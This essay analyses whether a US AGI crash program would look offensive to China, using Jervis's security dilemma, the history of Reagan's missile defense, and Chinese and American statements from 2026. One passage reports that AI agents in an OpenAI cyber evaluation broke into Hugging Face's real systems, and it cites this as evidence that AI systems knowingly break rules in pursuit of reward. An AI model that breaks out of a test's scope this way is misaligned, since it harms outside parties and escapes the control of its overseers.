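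In the worst of the worlds Jervis describes, attack has the advantage and outsiders can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A peaceful country has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, because defenses alone won't protect it. It also has to consider using them early, because it could lose them by waiting. Its rivals see an armed state that is ready to strike and can't know that it armed out of fear. Jervis expected this world to have arms races, crises that turn into wars, and very little cooperation, even among states that want to keep things as they are.

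The two conditions also interact. In the Bayesian example from the previous section, the rival put the chance that the announcing state was expansionist at 46 percent. Suppose the rival now sees the state build a weapon useful only for attack. If an expansionist state would build the weapon with probability 0.9 and a security-seeking state with probability 0.1, the rival's estimate rises to 89 percent. But if attack is so strong that defenses are hopeless, a security-seeking state would want the weapon too. If the security-seeking state would build it with probability 0.8, the estimate rises only to 49 percent. So even when a rival can distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, it learns little about a state's motives from seeing it build offensive weapons unless a security-seeking state could protect itself without them.

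Europe before 1914 is Jervis's closest historical match for the worst world, because leaders believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. But he also uses it as an example of the safest world, because the technology of the time favored defense, and Germany and France could both have made their borders very hard to cross. In the 1950s, the superpowers' leaders made the opposite mistake. They underestimated how much they could gain by striking first while both sides relied on vulnerable bombers, and Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if they had understood this.

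### Which world AGI would create

The case for a crash program assumes that the first country to build superintelligence can dominate the rest. If so, attack has an enormous advantage, which is one of the two conditions for the worst world, and a country that falls behind may never recover. Jervis recounts a similar American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

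A country's vulnerability determines how long it can wait to learn what a rival intends. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbors on every side and could be in serious danger by the time it was sure, so it interfered early and often. A government that believes AGI would give a rival a decisive advantage is in Austria's position, however large its territory and population.

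If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the outlook is better. Jervis treats secure nuclear retaliation as the equivalent of a strong defense. It is cheap compared with what an attacker would have to spend to overcome it, both sides can have it at once, and it removes the reason to strike first. The United States and China would still be unable to tell whether each other's AI programs were offensive or defensive, but neither would have to act on its worst guess.

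The balance between offense and defense could also differ by field. Fearon expects AGI to help the defender in conventional war. Rendall and colleagues report a fear that AGI would help attackers invent new biological weapons. They also write that AI could both strengthen cybersecurity and be a powerful tool for undermining it, including in the systems that control nuclear forces.

In cybersecurity, much would depend on who had the better system first. Suppose a widely used program contains 100 hidden flaws, and a defender's AI finds and repairs 95. If an attacker's AI has a 20 percent chance of finding each of the remaining five, it has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If the defender repairs 99, the attacker's chance falls to 20 percent. But if five flaws remain and the attacker's AI has a 90 percent chance of finding each, it will almost certainly find at least one.

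In this example, more capable AI helps whichever side can use it first. A country with a lead could use it for both defense and offense, first to repair its own software and then to look for flaws in the software of a rival that doesn't have the system yet. AI might make everyone's software safer in the long run, but Chinese planners would still have reason to worry about the months or years when only the United States had the better system.

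### How one system serves both purposes

Looking for flaws in software is the same work whether the aim is to repair them or to exploit them. The difference comes afterward, when a government can either report a flaw to the software's maker, which then repairs it for everyone, or give the information to an intelligence agency. Rival states cannot observe that decision by satellite.

Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A secret software flaw fits this rule, because an attacker can't use it once the victim has repaired it. But a worried rival could apply the rule only if it found out about the flaw. Public repairs are easier to interpret. An American program that regularly published repairs for software that China also uses would make China somewhat safer, though China couldn't know how many other flaws the program had kept secret.

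An incident in July 2026 shows how little may separate a test of hacking skill from an attack. AI companies run cyber evaluations to learn how dangerous a model could be. During one of OpenAI's, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organization that tests AI systems, each published a report on the incident in August. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

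To a foreign observer, the break-in suggests that a system can have offensive skill before anyone has chosen to use it for attack. It also suggests that a company or government could describe its intentions honestly and still be wrong about what its system would do. The incident is weaker evidence about defense, since the agents broke into a system rather than protecting one.

Biology has the same problem. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that someone could switch an AI model from drug discovery to pathogen design without any outward change at the laboratory. A laboratory's purpose was hard to judge from outside even before AI, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as an article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks notes.

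Nuclear defense is the protective use of AI that could most easily look like preparation for attack. AI that could find a rival's hidden launchers could also give earlier warning of a launch, and a missile defense that could stop retaliation could also save a city from an unprovoked attack.

A rival could learn little about the program's aims from its chips and staff. A data center can train a model for hospitals one month and a model for war planning the next. Researchers who make a general system better at reasoning improve it for every later use, including uses they would object to. Jervis identified pure defense with immobility, since a fort can't invade anyone. But software is easy to move, because its owner can quickly copy it to a computer on a warship or in an intelligence agency.

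American alliances would make offensive and defensive aims harder to tell apart. Jervis noted that peaceful states with many commitments often have to behave like aggressors, because they need forces that can reach an enemy that attacks another country. Even if the United States wanted only to protect Japan, it would still want AI that could find and disable Chinese ships and missile batteries.

Even protecting the data centers could look hostile. Mueller, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, reasonably observes that most ways of protecting AI facilities add little offensive power. But Jervis recalls that Hitler also built fortifications. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once these kept the French army out, the countries of central Europe would begin to see their foreign policies differently. If China's last resort against a dangerous American program were to disable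 it, strong protection would take that option away.

### Why the purpose can change without visible construction

In Jervis's safer worlds, a peaceful government gets a warning because an aggressor must first develop and deploy offensive weapons, which almost always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to hide. Neighbors can therefore keep fewer weapons and respond when they see the preparations.

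General AI would shorten or remove the warning that states get before a rival converts civilian technology to military use. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a drone network that monitors crops, which an army could adapt for reconnaissance or strikes with minor changes. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, commercially available drones quickly became weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect some AI conversions to take hours, where earlier conversions took months, because AI depends mainly on software and data. This is a forecast, and armies would still have to fit new software to their equipment and train people to use it.

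Ships and aircraft could also become harder to recognize as military. Outsiders can often identify a military vehicle by the space and equipment its crew needs. Vaynman and Volpe imagine a civilian cargo ship that uses AI to navigate without a crew and looks like any other cargo ship, even though it has been fitted with missile launchers.

If a data center switched from defensive to offensive work, the change would be invisible from outside. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that external signs alone could show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. The building would draw roughly the same electricity either way. To find out, a rival would need a spy, an intercepted message or permission to inspect, and even an inspection that found only defensive work couldn't guarantee that the work would stay defensive.

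The program's purpose could also change with the government. A president who wanted only protection could hand a finished system to a successor who wanted to use it offensively. That successor would not have to build anything, whereas one who inherited a line of forts would need an army before invading another country.

### Two questions that sound alike

People who ask whether an AGI program is "distinguishable" may be asking whether outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, or whether they could tell a defensive project from an offensive one. Outsiders who could identify a superintelligence project might still be unable to tell whether its aims were defensive.

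Katzke and Futerman argue that other countries could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. With present methods, they say, such a project would need the very largest data centers, filled with chips that experts can identify as AI chips, and other countries could observe the construction with satellites and other intelligence. For AI in general, however, Katzke and Futerman consider military and civilian uses nearly impossible to tell apart.

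Vaynman and Volpe compared the major weapon technologies of the last 150 years by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how integrated each technology is, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also highly integrated, they will see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement they are verifying.

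Ballistic missile silos are easy to find and to identify as military, because they are large, stay in one place and have no commercial use. Ships and aircraft have both military and commercial uses, but outsiders can usually tell the military ones by looking. Nuclear technology is harder to judge by sight, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments accepted nuclear inspections because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces.

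Vaynman and Volpe say AI in general falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because an outsider can't judge a system's purpose without seeing inside it, and can't see inside it without learning military and commercial secrets. They describe cyber weapons and space systems similarly.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would escape this zone. Nobody has built it yet, so it can't be part of the economy, and inspectors of the project would see less by accident. They suggest separating the computers that train a superintelligence from those that run military AI. They also argue that both sides would value a ban enough to accept losing some secrets.

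Their argument works best for size, but size only separates very large AI projects from small ones, and some of the large ones are commercial. A company training its next product and a government pursuing superintelligence could use similar buildings, the same chips and many of the same methods. An outsider who saw the building would learn that someone was training a very capable general model, but would still have to guess how far the builders meant to go.

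The claim about integration is also weaker than it looks, because the chips, staff and earlier models that would produce superintelligence are already part of the economy, even though superintelligence itself isn't yet. In an intelligence explosion, a company might run the AI systems doing its research on the same computers that serve its customers. Inspectors would then learn less from separating training computers from other computers than Katzke and Futerman hope.

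They name two developments that would change their answer. Developers might learn to spread one training run over many smaller data centers, or better algorithms might greatly reduce the computing power required. Either would make a superintelligence project harder to distinguish from other projects.

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether any country would gain a decisive lead. Vaynman and Volpe expect that none would, because leading countries would reach major advances at about the same time. Katzke and Futerman examine what would follow if one did. Governments that believed AGI would give a decisive advantage might accept inspections that they would refuse for an ordinary technology. But they would also have more reason to cheat, and more to lose if the other side cheated.

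Katzke and Futerman are probably right that other countries would notice a huge superintelligence project under present methods. They are less convincing when they suggest that outsiders could reliably tell it from the most ambitious civilian work. The distinction matters less for a declared program than for a secret one, because the government has already announced what it is building.

Rivals would still not know whether the project was meant for defense or attack, and Katzke and Futerman offer no way to tell. Their account of why a race could lead to war assumes that a rival would feel threatened even by a project its owner considered defensive. A project that is easy to find but hard to interpret may be the most alarming kind. Chinese planners would know where the data centers were but not what the United States would do with the resulting AGI.

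Governments can sometimes make a technology easier to interpret. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of American and Soviet rockets between the 1960s and the 1970s. At first both countries deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened silos at remote sites to survive an attack, while space agencies kept their liquid-fueled rockets above ground because they wanted to lift heavier payloads. Neither country made these changes to reassure anyone, but they allowed outsiders to tell a missile from a space rocket. Vaynman and Volpe think that separate hardware and procedures could do something similar for military AI.

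A rival can't tell from a missile silo whether its owner would fire first. Jervis classed land-based missiles as both offensive and defensive because they could retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles. Similarly, clear marks on military AI would help a rival find it, but not determine whether it was meant for attack or defense.

### Reagan's missile defense and the Soviet reading of it

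The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American missile defense program of the 1980s, is a useful test because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that it was military but disagreed about whether it was defensive.

President Ronald Reagan proposed a defense against nuclear missiles in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. He asked the scientists who had given the country nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete". Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Journalists soon called the program Star Wars because it might have put weapons in space to shoot down missiles. Reagan said the United States wanted neither military superiority nor political advantage, but he conceded that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy.

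The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, read it that way. In an interview *Pravda* published four days later, he said the plan might seem defensive to people who didn't know the subject. But the United States was still improving its offensive missiles, and he thought it wanted to be able to strike first, with a shield that would leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. He called the plan an attempt to disarm his country in the face of the American nuclear threat.

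A Soviet planner could reasonably worry that an American missile defense would support a first strike. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 warheads and the defense could stop 80 percent of them. If the Soviet Union attacked first with all of them, 200 would get through, so the shield would hardly protect the United States. But if the United States struck first and destroyed 95 percent of the warheads, only 50 would be left to retaliate, and 10 would get through. Ten nuclear explosions would still be a disaster, but the shield would help the United States far more if it struck first than if it were attacked first.

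Jervis had explained this reversal five years before Reagan's speech. When two countries keep the peace by holding each other's cities hostage, a country that protects its own cities gains the freedom to attack, so he classed city defenses as offensive. He also saw signs that the Soviet Union was trying to regain the ability to defend itself, and warned that this would create a severe security dilemma even if the Soviets had no aggressive plans. In 1983 it was the United States that sought such a defense, and the Soviet Union saw it as a threat.

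Reagan tried to answer the suspicion by offering to share the technology. He repeated the offer to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their summits in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out at Reykjavik that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union equipment for oil wells or dairies. Reagan may well have meant what he said, but he gave up nothing by making the promise. The technology did not exist yet, and a later president would have had to keep the promise.

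The Reykjavik talks failed over where to draw the line between research and testing for SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine the work to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, later reviewed the summit in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, using memoirs, Soviet documents and interviews. He found a history of deception, missed opportunities and misunderstandings. He always felt that SDI had helped to end the Cold War.

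In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) concluded from several official Soviet documents that the Soviet government was seriously concerned about the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but that the program was not decisive in moving arms control forward. In an earlier version of the work, Podvig (2013) judged that SDI had seriously complicated the negotiations. Podvig also notes that missile defense and space weapons remained among the most disputed subjects at the talks for most of the 1980s.

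Despite Andropov's language, the Soviet Union neither attacked nor pursued a shield on the American scale. Its planners concentrated on missiles that could get through a defense and weapons that could destroy satellites. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a large test model for a space weapon, which failed to reach orbit, but the project predated Reagan's speech. That year Gorbachev also stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and the two countries signed the agreement in December.

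The Soviet response was moderate partly because opinion in Moscow varied. Podvig found that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States ever had a single view of SDI. Soviet policy came out of a long process involving the armed forces, the defense industry and the political leadership. A leader's public accusation, even a sincere one, is therefore a poor guide to what his government will do.

### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

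The Soviet case gives some reason to expect that a rival would find countermeasures cheaper and safer than an attack. But the Soviet Union had years to respond, because a shield against thousands of missiles would have taken that long to build, and it had a very large arsenal with which to overwhelm the shield. China has far fewer nuclear weapons, and if it expected an intelligence explosion, it might doubt that it had years to respond.

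SDI had one main function, so Soviet engineers knew what they had to defeat. They could work out how a laser or an interceptor would have to work and design a missile to survive it. But an AGI program could threaten submarines, communications and conventional forces, and it might produce weapons that nobody had thought of. China could improve its countermeasures against the threats it knew about, as Fearon recommends, but it wouldn't know whether it had covered the important ones.

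The limit Gorbachev wanted at Reykjavik, which would have confined testing of space weapons to the laboratory, would be much less effective for AGI. A space weapon that has never left the laboratory can't shoot down a missile, and other countries can usually detect a test in space. For AGI, most of the dangerous progress could happen inside the laboratory. A model might become able to break into military networks during training, before its developers deployed it.

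Stopping an AGI program would also do more economic harm than cancelling SDI, which would have hurt mainly the contractors and laboratories that worked on it. The chips and methods behind AGI support commercial products too, so the United States would have strong economic reasons to continue even if it had no interest in military superiority. American officials could therefore give a believable peaceful explanation for a large program, but Chinese officials would have reason to distrust it because an expansionist government could give the same explanation.

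An offer to share would be easier to carry out with AI than it was with space weapons, because the owner could copy a finished model. But a shared model would give China the same ability to attack, which advocates of an American program want to prevent. If Washington offered a weaker version instead, Beijing would have to wonder what the full version could do.

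## What Chinese officials and analysts have said so far

Washington has not declared an AGI crash program, so Chinese officials have so far responded only to smaller things, such as export controls on chips, American executives' appeals for a slower pace, and the new American name for AI. In their best-known statements of 2026, they mostly treated AI as a competition in which the United States tries to hold China back, and sometimes as a shared danger. They did not accuse Washington of building AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

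### The foreign ministry

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would start calling AI "super intelligence" and that he hoped other countries would do the same. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The White House wrote that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China's own summary of the visit called it an "artificial intelligence dialogue", according to *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet.

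On 26 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the American wording. Zhao's report for the state broadcaster CCTV, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (赵, 2026), gives the full answer in Chinese. The spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the American *tifa*, or way of putting it. The spokesperson added that the parties could talk more and look for consensus, as the technology was still developing. The answer uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI three times and never uses "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) translates *tifa* as "choice of the term", which makes it a little clearer that China had not made the same choice.

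The ministry was politely declining, but its politeness is weak evidence that it was calm, because it had good reason to avoid spoiling a summit that had just ended. If an alarmed ministry would have answered this politely 80 percent of the time and a calm one 95 percent of the time, an observer who had put the chance of private alarm at 50 percent should lower it only to 46 percent.

Twelve days earlier the ministry had sounded much angrier. Amodei published his essay on pacing AI on 12 September. Two days later a ministry spokesman called American appeals to slow down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for hobbling a rival, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Indian newspaper Mint. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" and that the United States should keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China down.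 A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a proposal to slow the race while keeping China behind.

The ministry's tone had also changed in the spring. On 24 April its spokesman Guo Jiakun rejected American claims about the intellectual property of AI laboratories as "utterly groundless" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). On 19 May, a few days after Trump's visit to Beijing, he said that China and the United States, as two leading AI powers, needed to work together (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

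Guo and his colleagues state the government's official position, so their statements are more authoritative than a commentator's. But their tone depended on the week's events, and they complained after an American accusation or an unwelcome essay and were friendly after each summit. Even at their angriest, they accused the United States only of obstructing China's development, which is a milder charge than planning to disarm China or overthrow its government.

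### Xi Jinping, the security minister and the regulator

In a speech at a national AI conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, a concern that every country could share. He also called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". The Journal's reporters took this as veiled criticism of the American ban on exporting the most advanced AI chips to China.

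Xi was describing something close to the security dilemma, as seen by the country that becomes less safe. An American crash program announced as protection would fit his complaint. Even if he believed that Americans were sincerely afraid of China, he could still object that they were making themselves safer at China's expense.

At other times Xi has talked more about winning. He has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and he wants a Chinese AI industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes him calling technology "the main arena of international competition". China's current five-year plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy.

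Xi speaks with more authority than anyone else in China, but his prepared speeches are a poor guide to what he thinks in private. The private impressions that Yarhi-Milo found influential became known only when the archives opened.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence service. In an article that state media published on 13 September, he called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and, in the Journal's paraphrase, the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He also said AI threatened Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, and that these threats were worse if foreign adversaries exploited the technology.

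None of these threats requires AGI. Existing AI can already help a hacker attack a power grid or a propagandist attack the Party. The political worry dates back to at least 2023, when, Remler reports, Chinese military commentators argued that Western AI systems, trained on data reflecting Western political values, could subtly influence their users. So a Chinese security minister might feel threatened by an American crash program even if he was sure it would fail to produce AGI. Chen's job is also to look for foreign threats, and his ministry benefits when others take them seriously.

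China's cyberspace regulator has come closer to describing an intelligence explosion. In the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, it warned that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 edition, published on 14 September, the same day as the "fearmongering" remark, it added that AI was increasingly capable of deception.

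Remler is suspicious of such documents because he regards Chinese AI regulation as a means of political control, and he notes that the 2025 framework also counts "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. He may be right, but officials who wanted only to control chatbots didn't need to write about machines that copy themselves. At least one Chinese agency already understands part of what superintelligence could do, so an American program couldn't rely on the Chinese ignorance that Katzke and Futerman thought might keep a race safe. The regulator describes a sudden leap as a danger to everyone, and a Chinese strategist would see a particular danger to China if he also believed that the United States might make the leap first and stay in control of the result.

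### An analyst's reading of the new name and the Force

Scholars can write more freely than ministers, though censors limit them too. After the May summit, the AI governance center at Fudan University (2026) said the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States were promising. By October, at least one analyst sounded more competitive.

Mei Yang's essay *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'") examines Trump's renaming order and the Super Intelligence Force in detail (Mei 梅, 2026). Greater Bay Area Review published it on 15 October. Mei argues that the United States is moving AI out of industrial innovation and turning it into a "project of national strategic competition". The Chinese word translated as "project", *gongcheng*, also means engineering.

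Mei does not take the new name literally. Mei writes that today's models are still some distance from superintelligence in the strict sense, and that the Trump administration knows this, since its order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. In Mei's view, the name mainly serves a domestic purpose. Americans worry about their jobs, their privacy and the effect of data centers on their electricity bills, and those worries could lead to regulation. If the government attaches the frightening possibilities to a future "super intelligence", it can shield today's industry.

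That explanation doesn't fit the order well. Trump applied the new name to all existing AI, so it can't distinguish the current industry from future dangers. But Mei may be right about the domestic motive. Companies such as Nvidia, whose chief executive now calls data centers "Super Intelligence Factories", had their own reasons to adopt the term. Mei expects them to gain lighter regulation, more public resources and a larger role in national policy.

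Mei likens the Force to a method Beijing often uses for priorities, which is to put a senior leader in charge of a group from many departments and give the group a single task. Mei also compares the new American approach with the Second World War and the Cold War, when government direction, military demand and university research gave the United States its lead in semiconductors, aerospace and the internet.

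Mei may be mirror imaging here. In China, a group like this often means that the leadership is ready to move money and people, while the American Force has to write a report and review how agencies handle incidents. An analyst who knows the Chinese model well could easily overestimate the Force's power.

An intelligence chief leads the Force, and Mei connects this with the need to judge technical change and foreign competition correctly. That is a fairly mild reading of a fact that foreign governments might be expected to find threatening. The editor's introduction predicts that the two countries will compete and cooperate at the same time, and that the initiative will go to whichever country first turns AI into national strength. Mei treats the American measures as moves in a contest that China can win and does not describe them as preparation for an attack. But Mei is a commentator and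 does not speak for the government.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Setting | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Press briefing | Competition: American "coercion" |
| 19 May | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Press briefing | Cooperation |
| July | Xi Jinping | National AI conference | Shared risk, and security at others' expense |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, state security minister | Article in state media | Competition and foreign threats |
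| 14 September | Foreign ministry spokesman | Reply to American calls for a slower pace | Competition: an attempt to hobble a rival |
| 14 September | Cyberspace regulator | Safety framework | Shared risk |
| 26 September | Foreign ministry spokesperson | Answer to a reporter | Cooperation |
| 15 October | Mei Yang, analyst | Commentary outlet | Competition |

Nobody in the table mentions sabotaging or attacking an American program. This is weak evidence that China isn't considering it, because a government that was considering sabotage would not announce it in a newspaper, and a Chinese scholar who proposed it in public would be taking a personal risk. American analysts discuss sabotage and attacks openly, so comparing the two public debates would make the United States look more inclined to attack than China, whatever the two governments were planning.

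### How near superintelligence seems in China

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Journal that an existential threat from AI seemed distant to them. They believe they are still months or more behind the Americans, and they have more pressing problems. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab attributed this to faster progress in the United States, where laboratory staff may be seeing more dangerous systems than their Chinese counterparts. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of studying what their work might do to society.

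If Qian is right, much of Chinese researchers' doubt comes from what they have seen so far, and they could lose it quickly. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws automatically. According to the Journal, the Chinese government reacted with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match it. In August one of them, Z.AI, said it had. This is better evidence than any speech because it shows what Beijing did when an American system frightened it. The Journal would probably not have known about any secret response.

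Some in the Chinese AI industry set ambitious goals without needing an American shock to prompt them. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on the Touch High Project, an effort to develop systems that can improve themselves, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

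Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China and came away thinking that Chinese developers were highly competent but lacked money and determination. When he asked people there what might make the country take AGI more seriously, most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a prominent, state-led American project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that an American Manhattan Project could easily defeat its own purpose. He thought that if the United States wanted to keep its lead, it would do better to stay quiet, or to tighten its export controls a great deal before starting such a project.

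This is an informal account of what a few unnamed people guessed, and people sometimes repeat it as a stronger finding than it was. Still, the guess is reasonable, since a huge American program would itself be evidence that AGI was feasible. But Todd was asking what would make China join the race, and China might join without ever considering an attack. If joining did lead to an attack, it would more plausibly be because China found that it couldn't catch up and only then considered other options.

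CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, supports the view that China has not committed itself. Stokes considered four interpretations of the country's AI policy and found a "messy" mixture of all four. AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

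### How Americans read a possible Chinese breakthrough

China has not declared a crash program either, but RAND has run an exercise that imagines one. *Infinite Potential* describes the exercise, which RAND ran six times. RAND told participants that American intelligence had discovered a $200 billion Chinese program to reach AGI within 12 months. The participants then had to advise the president in a meeting with a simulated national security advisor. RAND designed the scenario as an acute crisis for American national or economic security, so the participants did not have to decide whether a Chinese program would be one.

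Remler reads China's existing AI industry in a similar way. He writes that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, "economic dominance" and great-power competition. When Chinese companies give away capable models or sell access to them cheaply, he sees a way to make other countries dependent on China, though the companies could describe it as ordinary business. He bases this mostly on the nature of the Chinese political system, in which he thinks no company can refuse the Party, so it is hard to see what a Chinese company could do to change his mind. It is just as hard to see what the United States could do to change the minds of Chinese analysts who explain every American policy by a desire for hegemony.

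Stokes published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026, and it soon became an example of how such texts spread. In the summary on the think tank's website, he makes nine recommendations. One is to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI. He does not call for military strikes in the summary.

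Stokes does not assume that AGI would be decisive. He writes that a country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. Yet he wants his government to work out in advance when it might intervene. A Chinese official who shared his doubts could recommend the same planning about the United States, so a government may not need to believe that AGI would bring permanent dominance to start planning against a rival's program.

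The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on an online event on 3 September where Stokes discussed his work. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The newspaper also reported that he had written about strikes on Chinese data centers, including preventive strikes before China had AGI, and about the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. It summed this up, in its own words, as a call to prepare for "extreme measures".

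Other outlets made the story simpler and more alarming. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote that Stokes wanted drills "up to and including" strikes, and presented this as an idea for flattening the competition. In Wilkins's version, a country that had fallen behind "could" try to sabotage the leader's systems. In TechRadar's version, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes said that the United States "should" try to do so. Both articles claimed that he considered AGI inevitable, but he made no prediction and only asked readers to suppose that it had emerged or soon would.

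Stokes seems to have discussed strikes as a possibility that the government should think through, with a warning attached, but the headlines turned this into a proposal. In a quotation that TechRadar printed, Stokes describes missiles and bombs as the final option, the "most dangerous" one and the one with the most risk of escalation. A reader on an online forum called the coverage propaganda and wrongly suspected that the lines about bombing were invented, because they were nowhere in the report. The reader had probably searched the web page, which has only the summary, the recommendations and the introduction. Some of the quotations are also missing from the South China Morning Post's article, so journalists most likely took them from the full report.

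### The reply from Chinese state media

Within days, the state-run newspaper Global Times responded with *Military strikes on China's data centers*, which called the report "highly inflammatory" and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It described the report as an extreme form of America's "tech-hegemony mindset" and as a sign that the containment of Chinese technology was turning from a contest over rules into fantasies of force. Of the Chinese texts from these months, this one comes closest to the hostile reading of American AI policy, and it was responding to a think tank's advice about a Chinese program that doesn't exist.

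The newspaper knew that Stokes no longer worked for the government, but it treated him as nearly official. It pointed to his years in the White House and to Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS in 2007 and later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It warned that ideas like Stokes's could become policy as people move from think tanks into government. CNAS states in its publications that it takes no institutional positions and that its authors speak for themselves. But such moves do happen in Washington, in both directions, and a Chinese reader would be unwise to ignore them.

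The newspaper made a weaker argument when it quoted Stokes as saying that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" and called this a frank admission that he had wanted to influence policy all along. He had been explaining how an earlier generation of officials learned to think about nuclear weapons. If Chinese commentators can read a remark like that as a confession, they would read many more confessions into the speeches and hearings that a real American program would need.

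Global Times also warned that the global digital order would collapse if a country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labeled a "strategic threat". Applied consistently, that principle would also rule out a Chinese attack on American data centers. But the only strikes under public discussion at the time were American, so the newspaper had nothing to lose by saying this.

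## When acting early looks better than waiting

The American or Chinese government might attack the other's AGI project rather than wait, even if it believed everything the other side said about its intentions, because a promise does little to bind a state that later becomes much stronger. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. In 2026 American analysts discussed attacks on a Chinese project far more openly than Chinese analysts discussed attacks on an American one.

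### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

War is wasteful, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong country with an 80 percent chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country handed over 80 percent of the expected spoils, both would avoid the losses of fighting.

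In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that states fight partly because they hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But it couldn't have convinced the Russians without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder. A government whose AI could break into enemy networks would have the same problem, because a demonstration would show the enemy what to repair.

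The other part of Fearon's answer applies even when nobody hides anything, each state understands the other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. The two may still fail to settle, because no court or police force can make a state keep its word. Even if the American program were defensive and Xi knew it, the United States would still disagree with China about Taiwan, trade and much else. Once it was far stronger, it would have little reason to settle those disputes on today's terms.

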